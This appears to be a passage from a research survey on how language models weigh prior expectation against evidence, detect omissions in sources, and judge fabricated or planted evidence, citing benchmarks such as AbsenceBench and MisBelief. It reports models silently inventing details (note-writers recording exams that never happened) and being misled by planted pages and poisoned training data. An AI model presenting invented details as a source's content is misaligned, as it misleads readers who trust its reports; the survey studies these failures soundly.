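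The sample is small and entirely synthetic. Real laboratories rarely reverse all their results, and real disagreements are seldom just yes-or-no comparisons. A model suggested the expected directions, and no expert had validated them. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the experiments and later took the test in fresh sessions, which may have given it an advantage. The test is better evidence that expectation can change an answer than of how often this happens in ordinary use.

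### Plausibility effects in reasoning

Psychologists have long known that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, illustrate this with two invalid arguments of the same form. In the first, all students read and some readers write essays, so some students must write essays. In the second, all students read and some readers are professors, so some students must be professors. People accept the first much more readily. Language models of the time, including GPT-3.5, had the same bias on arguments of this type. On simpler inferences, believability had no significant effect on the accuracy of either people or models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the bias from human writing, or may learn it because most of the text they have to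 predict is believable.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measures how much a conclusion's believability affects models' judgments of whether an argument is valid. It compares accuracy when belief supports the correct verdict with accuracy when belief opposes it. Qwen2.5 32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 68% of those with true ones. The average gap in accuracy was 35 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the gap to 10 points, and in the newer Qwen3 14B it fell from 21 points to 1.

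Another remedy is to remove the content. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a shared task on this bias, rewrites each argument in a standard logical form and then checks its validity with a fixed program. This sharply reduced the effect.

The request to formalize in the laboratory puzzle resembles this remedy, but logic exercises supply all the premises, and an argument's validity by definition doesn't depend on its content. The difficult part of the laboratory reports was deciding which statements belonged together, which the model had to do before it could formalize anything. If it pairs the wrong findings, a formal check will confirm an answer to the wrong problem.

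### When prior knowledge should win

Relying on prior expectations is often right in science. Suppose earlier trials make it 99 to 1 that a drug lowers blood pressure, and a new set of reports is five times as likely if the drug raises it. Dividing 99 by 5 leaves odds of about 20 to 1 that the drug lowers it, so a reader who followed the new reports would probably be wrong. Human reviewers also consider plausibility. The medical review *Immunopathology of metabolic syndrome* lists biological plausibility, study design and sample size among its criteria for judging conflicting evidence.

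Zeevi and colleagues also do not treat an answer as more scientifically correct because it follows the constraints more strictly. Their rival answer broke only one more constraint than the best-supported answer and fitted the expected biology much better, so a scientist might reasonably prefer it. However, the prompts allowed for one inconsistent relation and the rival answer needed two, which weakens this defence.

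Calculating how far to update a belief is probably not the main obstacle for current models. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern reasoning models combine a stated prior with evidence exactly, though models that answer without reasoning do not. Real documents rarely state a prior, so a model has to supply its own and decide which findings count as evidence. Models can also give new evidence too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models making a series of choices overreacted to new data, especially to the first results.

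*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found the opposite when agents analysed data files from single-cell biology. Claude agents answered 95% of 18 multiple-choice questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different option, the agents followed the change in only 61% of runs. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised that share from 58% to 93%. This suggests that the agents could read the evidence but gave more weight to their prior knowledge.

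Zhang and Li acknowledge that a scientist might also distrust data that contradict established biology. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. If a new test of the resin gave 95 °C, 120 °C could still be a sensible answer for someone using it, provided the model disclosed that it had set the test aside because resins of this kind usually need more heat. The reader could then check whether the test had used a thinner layer.

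## Noticing what a source leaves out

A reader can easily check whether a test of the resin used a thinner layer if the paper gives the thickness. If it doesn't, a reader who never thinks of thickness will accept the reported result as it stands. Unlike a contradiction, an omission doesn't leave two statements to compare, so the reader has to know from somewhere else what is missing.

That knowledge can come from different places, which gives three tasks of rising difficulty:

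1. Spotting a gap with the full version at hand. Someone who has both the journal paper and a summary of it can see that the summary drops the thinner layer.
2. Spotting a gap from general knowledge of what such a document should contain. Someone who has only the patent can notice that it names no best temperature, because working instructions for a resin normally would.
3. Spotting that the author left something out on purpose. This takes evidence of what the applicant knew and wanted, as well as the gap itself.

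### Missing lines in a copied text

Even the easiest task, comparing a shortened document with its original, was too hard for most models in 2025. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models both versions and asked them to list the missing lines. Its 4,302 tasks used three types of text: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of evenly spaced numbers in ascending, descending or random order, and proposed code changes from 20 busy projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The team removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers. From the code changes, they removed only lines that marked an addition or deletion and appeared once, so that every gap had a single right answer.

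Scores are F1 values, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that copied out the whole original would find every missing line but score only about 18, because nine in ten of the lines it listed would not be missing.

| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
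| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 60.7 | 38.9 | 78.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Grok 3 mini (reasoning) | 44.5 | 36.4 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 40.5 | 31.6 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 29.0 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 31.3 | 45.0 | 30.2 |
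| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6 | 28.7 | 37.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.4 | 26.8 | 45.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 23.1 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 26.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

The models were far better at finding added text than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. On missing lines, the same models scored between 30.2 and 73.5 on poems and no more than 35.7 on code changes. Reasoning before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average by only 2.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.6, and it used about 8,000 extra tokens (word pieces) per task. That is roughly three times the length of the average document, so the models may have been writing the text out again to find the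 gaps.

In a further test, the share of missing lines varied from 0 to 50%, and models did worse when fewer lines were missing, most clearly on poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are missing, several often go missing in a row, so a model can copy a long run of the original, while scattered gaps force it to stop and start again. If the same holds for prose, it is a problem for technical reading, where the omission that matters may be a single condition in a long paper.

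The researchers attribute the poor scores to attention, the step in which a model compares each piece of text with the pieces before it and draws most on those that match best. A deleted line has no position in the shortened copy, so attention has nothing there to match. To test this explanation, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Using a row of ten underscores as the marker also helped, but less.

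The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which is part of the task. Even with the markers, GPT-4.1 mini got only about halfway. Two models scored above 95 on numbers without markers, so the design of these networks can't completely prevent them from noticing gaps.

Newer models have closed part of the gap. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a standard format for describing evaluations, reran AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Claude scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code changes, it scored 44.7 with test code written from the AbsenceBench paper and 23.4 with test code written from a description in the new format, so that score depends partly on the test code. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench leaderboard still listed only the original 14 models, and evidence on later models comes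 from harder tasks.

### Missing facts in a summary

AbsenceBench removes whole lines, which a short program could find by comparing the two versions. A summary uses different words from its source, so there are no matching lines to compare. "The resin reaches full strength at 95 °C" is faithful to the journal paper, but it is misleading if the summary leaves out the thinner layer. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) look for such omissions by changing one fact in the source, such as the thickness, and measuring how much less likely a model then rates the same summary. If the estimate barely changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. The measure still reacts to wording as well as meaning, which they call the main remaining problem.

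The largest test of the problem uses medical notes that a program drafts from consultation transcripts. Clinics and vendors often check such notes with a second model, called a judge. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes against their transcripts, then made 500 faulty copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a judge, all built on an OpenAI model, scored every note. They gave the faulty copy a lower score than the original in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing one. Guessing would give 50%.

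In real use, a judge sees one note without a correct copy to compare it with. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so a flag was almost no evidence of an omission. Asking for completeness as well as accuracy made the yes-or-no judges flag more notes of both kinds. Two of the eight designs had the same weakness when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the OpenAI model, although one of them caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught both at about the same rate, but only a quarter to a third of each.

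### Missing details in technical papers

Technical papers often leave out what another team would need to repeat the work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 85 articles that used language models in software research. Thirty-five supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied material too incomplete to use. Five studies were suitable for a reproduction attempt, and none could be fully reproduced, partly because companies had since withdrawn the models. Human reviewers had accepted papers with such gaps. According to *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), papers in established venues consistently named the model version but often gave other necessary details only in part, or not at all.

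Where the code is available, it can serve as a fuller account of the method. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, mostly in AI, from complaints on GitHub and attempts to reproduce published work. It adds 543 that GPT-5 created by editing code, some of it from physics, statistics and biology. Baumgärtner and Gurevych asked 22 models to list the mismatches between each paper and its code. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones.

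| Model | Real mismatches | Step in the paper, absent from the code | Code differs from the paper | Detail in the code, absent from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.1% | 68.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 70.1% | 63.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 62.7% | 56.4% | 41.9% |

The last three columns combine real and artificial cases, which probably inflates GPT-5's scores, since it wrote the artificial ones. All three models had the most trouble with details missing from the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute this to the many details in code that no paper needs to mention, which mean a model has to judge which omissions matter. Checking the paper against the code is easier because everything in the method section should appear in the code, so a model can take each sentence and look for it.

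Models missed far more than they invented. The two researchers checked 51 reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro that were not on their list and found 48 to be correct. Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which their training was least likely to cover, so some of their success on older papers may come from what they learned in training.

Newer models and a better procedure have raised the scores considerably. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the 92 real cases. They observed that a single model tends to start from the paper and search the code, which can't reveal details found only in the code. In their system, some agents check the paper's claims against the code, and others check the code's notable steps against the paper.

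| Set-up with GPT-5.4 | Real mismatches found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked for mismatches | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One model, told to check in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents checking in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude, which adds filters and a second look | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Across four models, the average gain over a single model was largest for details missing from the paper, at 28.5 percentage points. The filters discard code that doesn't matter for the paper. Code that compresses a model's numbers, for instance, is essential in a paper about making models smaller but trivial in most others. Without this filtering, precision fell to 74.3%. These scores are not strictly comparable with those of Baumgärtner and Gurevych, because Liu and colleagues used a different model as grader, counted a report as wrong only if it was invalid or trivial, and ignored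 sound reports missing from the original list.

Many documents have no code or fuller version to compare them with. A model then has to use knowledge of the field to judge what is missing, as a reviewer does when looking for undeclared weaknesses. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) tests this on AI papers. Its procedure isolates the parts on methods and experimental design, turns the abstract into a search query, and selects the five most relevant papers. Related work can show which comparisons or checks a study would normally include.

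### Filling the gap without flagging it

A model's knowledge of what a document should contain can help it notice a gap, or lead it to fill the gap itself. Models typically fail by filling the gap, which is hard to catch because the result looks like an ordinary answer. In an audit by Fox and colleagues, two of three commercial note-writing products recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. They had rewritten what patients said about their history as examination findings.

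Liu and colleagues found that an agent reading a technical paper's general description of a method often assumed one specific way of carrying it out and treated that as the paper's claim. If the code used another valid way, the agent reported a conflict that didn't exist. Dude counters this by sending the claim back to an agent that checks what the paper supports. Without that step, precision fell from 93.7% to 87.3%.

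Gap-filling can also change a result. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) had agents reproduce 13 astronomy papers published in *Nature*, and 11 of the papers left at least one choice open. In a closer study of one paper, 12 workable readings of the method gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). That range runs from 20% below to 31% above the published value of about 2.70, which one reading recovered. An agent that silently picks one reading therefore presents its own choice as the paper's. Someone without the authors' background knowledge can't tell which reading they used, though this doesn't make the papers' conclusions unreliable.

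Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, measured how convincing such fillings look. They removed one to three consecutive sentences from encyclopedia articles, news reports and short stories, and asked 20 open models to fill the resulting 9,142 gaps. GPT-4.1 mini rated each filling from 1 to 5 on fluency, fit with the surrounding text, coherence, consistency and informativeness. The average was 3.80 when the models were given moderately detailed instructions. Gemma 2 2B had the best score at 4.02, so even one of the smallest models can write a filling that reads well.

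None of the five ratings measures whether the filling is true. One measures whether it is grounded in the surrounding text, but a false sentence can be too. If someone deleted the heating time from the resin paper, "for one hour" and "for two hours" would fit equally well. The ratings were also only weakly related to how closely a filling resembled the deleted sentences. The strongest correlation between any rating and any measure of similarity was 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fewer than 0.15% of the fillings nearly reproduced the original wording, which shows that the models were composing new text rather than recalling the old. The other fillings could still be correct, since a correct sentence can use different words.

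In texts of five or six sentences, up to 16% of fillings received low ratings, compared with less than 2% in texts of 20 sentences or more. If the same is true of technical documents, readers can't expect an invented detail in a long paper to stand out as awkward. The study asked models to fill every gap, so they had no reason to flag one they couldn't fill. Someone using a model to read sources should instead ask it to name each gap and leave it empty.

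### Checking for expected items

"Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look for. "Does the document state the layer thickness?" has a definite answer. Fox and colleagues found that rewriting the question in this way was the most effective remedy they tried. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes weak items and grades the rest by importance.
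3. A model checks each fact separately and records whether the note contains it.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also tested a single prompt that tells a model to make the list and check it in one go, with room to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge | 42.3% | 32.1% |
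| List, then separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both checklist methods still miss most omissions, but their flags are informative, and checking each item separately also identifies the missing fact. Giving a judge the list accounted for about a third of the improvement in ranking sound notes above faulty ones, and asking for a verdict on each item accounted for the rest. The way the program combines the verdicts also matters. Averaging them caught 7.6% of the omissions, because one missing fact among nearly 40 hardly changed the result. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the same notes, with the same share of false alarms.

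A model could write a checklist before opening the resin patent, starting with the information someone needs to set an oven.

| Expected item | What the patent gives | Verdict | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resin and grade | A family of resins that includes this one | Partial | Critical |
| Temperature for full strength | 60 to 200 °C, with no best point | Partial | Critical |
| Layer thickness | Nothing | Absent | Critical |
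| Heating time | 10 minutes to 24 hours | Partial | Critical |
| Measured strength | Nothing | Absent | Critical |
| Make of oven | Nothing | Absent | Minor |

The list lets a model report that the patent doesn't establish the temperature, because it gives no best point, thickness or strength results. Without the list, the model might offer 130 °C, the midpoint of the patent's range, which would sound reasonable. The model can also search other sources for the details missing from the empty rows. The data sheet and the journal paper give the thickness.

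If the model reads the patent before writing the list, it may list only what the patent covers. The items can come from other documents on the same subject or from older documents of the same type. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, so that it learned which facts clinicians normally include. In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary flagged by this detector, compared with 3.3 flagged by a method that relied on a language model throughout.

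A list of expected facts can be too long to be useful. Fox and colleagues tried a simple recipe that checked about 62 facts per consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of complete notes because sound notes routinely leave out minor facts. A list also can't reveal the omission of something that isn't on it. If humidity affected the resin but none of the documents behind the list mentioned it, the patent's omission of humidity would go unnoticed. Fox and colleagues also found that when a note left a fact out of its proper place but mentioned it elsewhere, the separate checks never raised a flag and the single prompt caught 4 of 57 cases.

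### Omission on purpose

A checklist can show that the patent lacks a best temperature, but not why. The tests above don't measure this either, because Fu and colleagues and Fox and colleagues deliberately removed material but scored models only on finding the gap. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) comes closer, since it treats omission as a sign of misleading news. When there is no other coverage to compare, it prompts a language model to suggest what an article left out, and one version of the prompt lists eight types of omission as a guide. But its goal is to classify the article as misinformation, and an author can mislead by omission without intending to.

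Omissions often have innocent explanations. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that papers and code differ because different people write them, because authors simplify for readability, or because someone updates the code later. Patents routinely claim wide ranges. If nearly every applicant does so, whether or not they know the best temperature, a wide range alone is hardly evidence that a particular applicant withheld that temperature.

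The evidence would be stronger if the resin's maker had filed the patent and its laboratory records showed that it already knew 120 °C worked best, though that would establish knowledge, not motive. A vague temperature range would also look more deliberate if the patent gave exact figures for every other step. Neither sign is conclusive, so a model that reports them should state the gap as a fact and the motive as an inference.

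Whatever the applicant's motive for leaving out the temperature, someone setting an oven can't get it from the patent. Inferring a figure that an author deliberately withheld is a separate task. The motive does affect how far to trust the applicant's other statements, as it does for whoever gave the 150 °C figure.

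## Judging evidence that was made up to mislead

The false claim that the resin needs 150 °C is either a mistake or a deliberate deception. A mistake often conflicts with something nearby, such as a table that still gives 120 °C, but an author who wants to mislead can find and remove these conflicts before publishing. The misleading document may then be more consistent than an honest one, since honest authors make many mistakes, as Bianchi and colleagues found in an audit of published AI papers.

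| Check | If 150 °C is an honest mistake | If a rival invented it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the text and tables agree? | Perhaps not, since the slip may affect only one of them | Yes, because the rival wrote both |
| Does the heating time suit the temperature? | Perhaps not | Yes, because the rival would adjust it |
| Is the figure believable? | Only by chance | Yes, because the rival would choose a believable one |
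| Do other documents repeat it? | Yes, if people copied it | Yes, if people copied it or the rival wrote those too |
| Is there a test record? | Often, and it shows the right figure | No, unless the rival forged one |

A reader can run the first three checks using only the document, and fabricated evidence passes them more easily than a mistake does. The last check requires evidence that the author did not control or could not easily have forged.

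Invented material doesn't prove an intention to mislead. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, treats this and similar cases as failures of AI-assisted research, not as deception. Looking up the citations exposes such errors because the cited works don't exist, but a deceiver can also publish the cited work so that the lookup finds it.

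### Belief in false claims with polished evidence

MisBelief, a benchmark from January 2026, tests how models judge evidence that has been refined to be more persuasive. It draws on 1,600 news articles on eight subjects, including health, sports and science. A language model wrote three false claims about each article, 4,800 in all. Easy claims contained an obvious error or exaggeration, medium ones mixed true and false details, and hard ones stayed close to the article but were still wrong.

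Models then produced three short pieces of evidence for each claim. In up to five rounds of revision, one model assessed how authentic a piece looked and another rewrote it in response. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), using only the prompt and their training. The seven include Qwen-turbo, tested with and without reasoning. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the newest.

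Average belief in the hard claims:

| Model | No evidence | First draft of evidence | One revision | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-turbo (reasoning) | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
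| Qwen-turbo (no reasoning) | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

After three revisions, belief had risen by an average of 93.0% across all models and difficulty levels. Percentage increases are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, and they are largest for the easy claims, which had the lowest initial scores. GPT-5's belief in easy claims rose by 140%, but only from 1.19 to 2.86, which still indicates distrust. The change on hard claims matters more. Without evidence, GPT-5 rated 95.3% of them at 3 or below, which the researchers counted as a correct rejection. After three revisions, it rated only 25.6% of them that low.

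The first drafts of the evidence had little effect, and some models trusted the hard claims slightly less after reading the drafts. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and internet access across Latin America for hours. Its first draft of evidence was a casual comment, which the reviewing model dismissed as a common misconception. The third revision named a national broadcaster and local astronomers, and the reviewing model called its presentation authentic but noted that it could not verify the broadcast.

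The quality of the made-up evidence mattered more than the number of pieces. A single piece, revised three times, raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%. Counting sources would not protect a reader against this or against the copied 150 °C figure.

The researchers' evidence that larger models may be easier to persuade is weak. Qwen2.5 72B ended up believing the false claims more than the 32B version did, but it also started higher on the hard claims, and its score rose by 1.29 points against 1.79 for the smaller model. The comparison for reasoning is cleaner because Qwen-turbo started at about 2 in both modes, then reached 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reason builds on whatever premises it receives and checks them less against what it knows. Hu et al. (2026), using material from real rumours, also found that models with stronger reasoning were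 easier to mislead.

The effect was similar but smaller on false claims that people had actually spread. On 250 such claims from 16 existing collections, GPT-5's belief score rose from 1.65 to 3.14 after five revisions, a final score closer to uncertainty than to trust.

To test whether belief in the claims affected advice, the researchers wrote 800 related everyday questions, such as whether to get vaccinated. GPT-5's suggestions changed in 29% of cases, often from cautious to potentially harmful, and Qwen2.5 72B's changed in 37.6%. GPT-5's suggestions stayed much the same in the other 71%, perhaps because many practical decisions don't depend on one news item. The researchers drew the questions only from cases in which the evidence had already reversed GPT-5's judgment, so these rates don't describe all cases. GPT-5 also judged whether two suggestions differed.

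### Whether good evidence should persuade

One objection to the experiment is that a reader who can't look anything up *should* believe a claim more after seeing good evidence for it. The models were prompted to judge each claim on the evidence provided. A model whose beliefs didn't change with evidence would also be useless for reading technical sources, because it couldn't learn the resin's temperature from the data sheet.

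The researchers asked two specialists in detecting misinformation to rate fabricated pieces without using search engines. The specialists judged 89.5% of them credible. A rating of 3 out of 5, "moderately credible", was enough to count as credible, but when a model gave a claim a 3, the researchers counted it as disbelief. The two results therefore can't show whether models are more gullible than people.

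The objection is right about honest evidence, but it doesn't settle how much to believe evidence that someone may have planted. A document's weight depends on how much more likely it is to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives 150 °C a 10% chance of being right, then finds a laboratory report that supports it. Suppose also that such a report would turn up 45% of the time if the figure were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. The report is nine times as likely if the figure is right, so the odds should rise from 1:9 to 1:1, or a 50% chance.

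Now suppose a rival sometimes plants such reports whether or not the figure is right, which adds 35 percentage points to both chances. The report then turns up 80% of the time if the figure is right and 40% if it is wrong. Because the report is only twice as likely when the figure is right, the odds become 2 to 9, or about an 18% chance that the figure is right. The quality of the writing doesn't change the calculation, because the rival would write the report well in either case.

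A cautious model should therefore move some way toward a well-supported claim, but less far when somebody has a reason to plant evidence. MisBelief shows that better presentation can take a model from rejecting a false claim to trusting it, but it doesn't establish how far a model should move. Every claim in it was false, so a model that distrusted all claims without a source would have started with an excellent score. Without true claims backed by honest evidence, the study also can't show whether models give honest evidence any more weight than fabrications. The claims came from the news, so applying the results to technical papers is an inference.

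### Asking about the intent behind evidence

The MisBelief researchers also tested a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model reads the claim and the evidence before the first model does. It explains how the evidence would change a reader's belief and puts a warning in front of the evidence. The idea is that polished evidence is hard to disprove, but its purpose may be easier to see.

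Average belief in the hard claims after three revisions, by the model that wrote the warning:

| Model reading the evidence | No warning | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Warnings from GPT-4.1 reduced belief by an average of 31.8% across difficulty levels, and warnings from Qwen2.5 72B by 11.0%. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabrications, which the researchers think made it better at spotting them. A defender rarely knows which model, if any, an unknown author used, so the smaller reduction is more realistic. Even with the best warnings, GPT-5's belief in the hard claims stayed well above the 1.94 it gave them with no evidence.

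The analyst probably does not detect deception. To show that intent is recognizable, the researchers had GPT-5 sort the fabrications, and it classed about 99% of them as supporting the claim, directly or indirectly. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this result does not distinguish fabricated evidence from honest evidence. The analyst is told to give a warning whenever evidence implies that the claim is true, so the manufacturer's data sheet would trigger a warning for the 120 °C claim.

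The researchers tested the defence only on false claims, so they did not measure whether it also lowers belief in true ones. If warnings lower belief in true and false claims by the same amount, they make a model harder to convince but no better at telling the two apart. In a field where most documents are honest, that would do more harm than good.

Work on published research suggests that a model suspicious of everything could wrongly flag many sound sources. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) asked three open models whether journal articles contained "clear errors" of method, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. In each of eight journals, Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles it answered on. GPT-OSS 120B did so in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. A manual check of 30 articles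 found only two plausible cases.

Suspicion of an author can also spread to that author's honest work. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with many retractions, and on papers by others. The chatbots wrongly called almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of valid papers by other authors. Whether a journal has retracted a paper is a matter of record, even though a reader may have good reason to trust Boldt's remaining papers less.

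Suspected intent to mislead is a better reason to check a claim than to reject it. In the resin case, a model could consider who would gain if readers believed 150 °C and who would gain if they believed 120 °C. The maker would gain from the lower figure because it makes the resin look cheap to process. If both authors have a motive to mislead, the model needs a test record or an independent measurement to decide between them.

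### Planted and retracted sources in real answers

Real deceptions are often cruder than those in MisBelief. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was all made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

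In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when a user only described symptoms, chatbots suggested common conditions first and reached bixonimania after ruling those out. A peer-reviewed paper later cited the invented work as if the condition were real, which she thinks made it look more credible to the models. She set out to show how information gets into models, not to measure how often they accept false information.

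The planted papers probably succeeded because nobody else had written about bixonimania. Polish can't explain it, since even a casual reading showed they were fake. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana et al., 2026) calls such a gap a data void, a subject with so little information that deceivers can easily become its most authoritative source. Many technical questions, including the one about the resin, also have very little written about them.

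Data voids may also help explain why tests of political propaganda disagree. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) cites a test of four chatbots with 13 prompts in which 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checkers have written about many well-known stories like these, so a model has rebuttals to draw on.

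Language models have done less well on narrower subjects. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarizes a test that the US broadcaster NPR reported in October 2026. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. About half the answers, 19 in all, cited a network of sites that look like local newspapers and promote Democratic candidates. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR couldn't establish who runs the sites. Even if every story were accurate, the site would still mislead readers, who would take it for a newspaper that covers all the candidates.

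Planted pages can also reach a model through its training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found Pravda network content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. The audit also found signs that models had absorbed some of this content. Removing a page from the web would not undo its effect on a model that had already learned from it.

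Retracted papers pose a related problem, though papers can be retracted for honest errors as well as fraud. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The questions ranged from asking for an overview of the topic to asking whether and why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, with fully correct answers for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made specially for research, had fully correct answers for none. Depending on the tool, 13% to 53% of the retracted papers appeared in topic overviews without a warning. Ten of the papers were the most cited retracted papers on record, so they were especially likely to come up. The grading was also strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily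 criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

Models that can't search do worse. Thelwall gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, early enough for the retractions to be in their training data. The models classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted, often because the abstract didn't mention a retraction. An abstract written before the retraction can't mention it, so a model has to look up the paper's current status. An agent that can search can do this, but its search may return planted pages.

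## How research agents handle a false document among true ones

When an agent's search returns a planted page, it usually returns genuine pages too. The models in the MisBelief test had only the fabricated evidence and could not look anything up. A research agent can search again, open the records behind a claim and compare them. To test whether agents do this, several 2026 studies added false documents to collections that still contained the truth.

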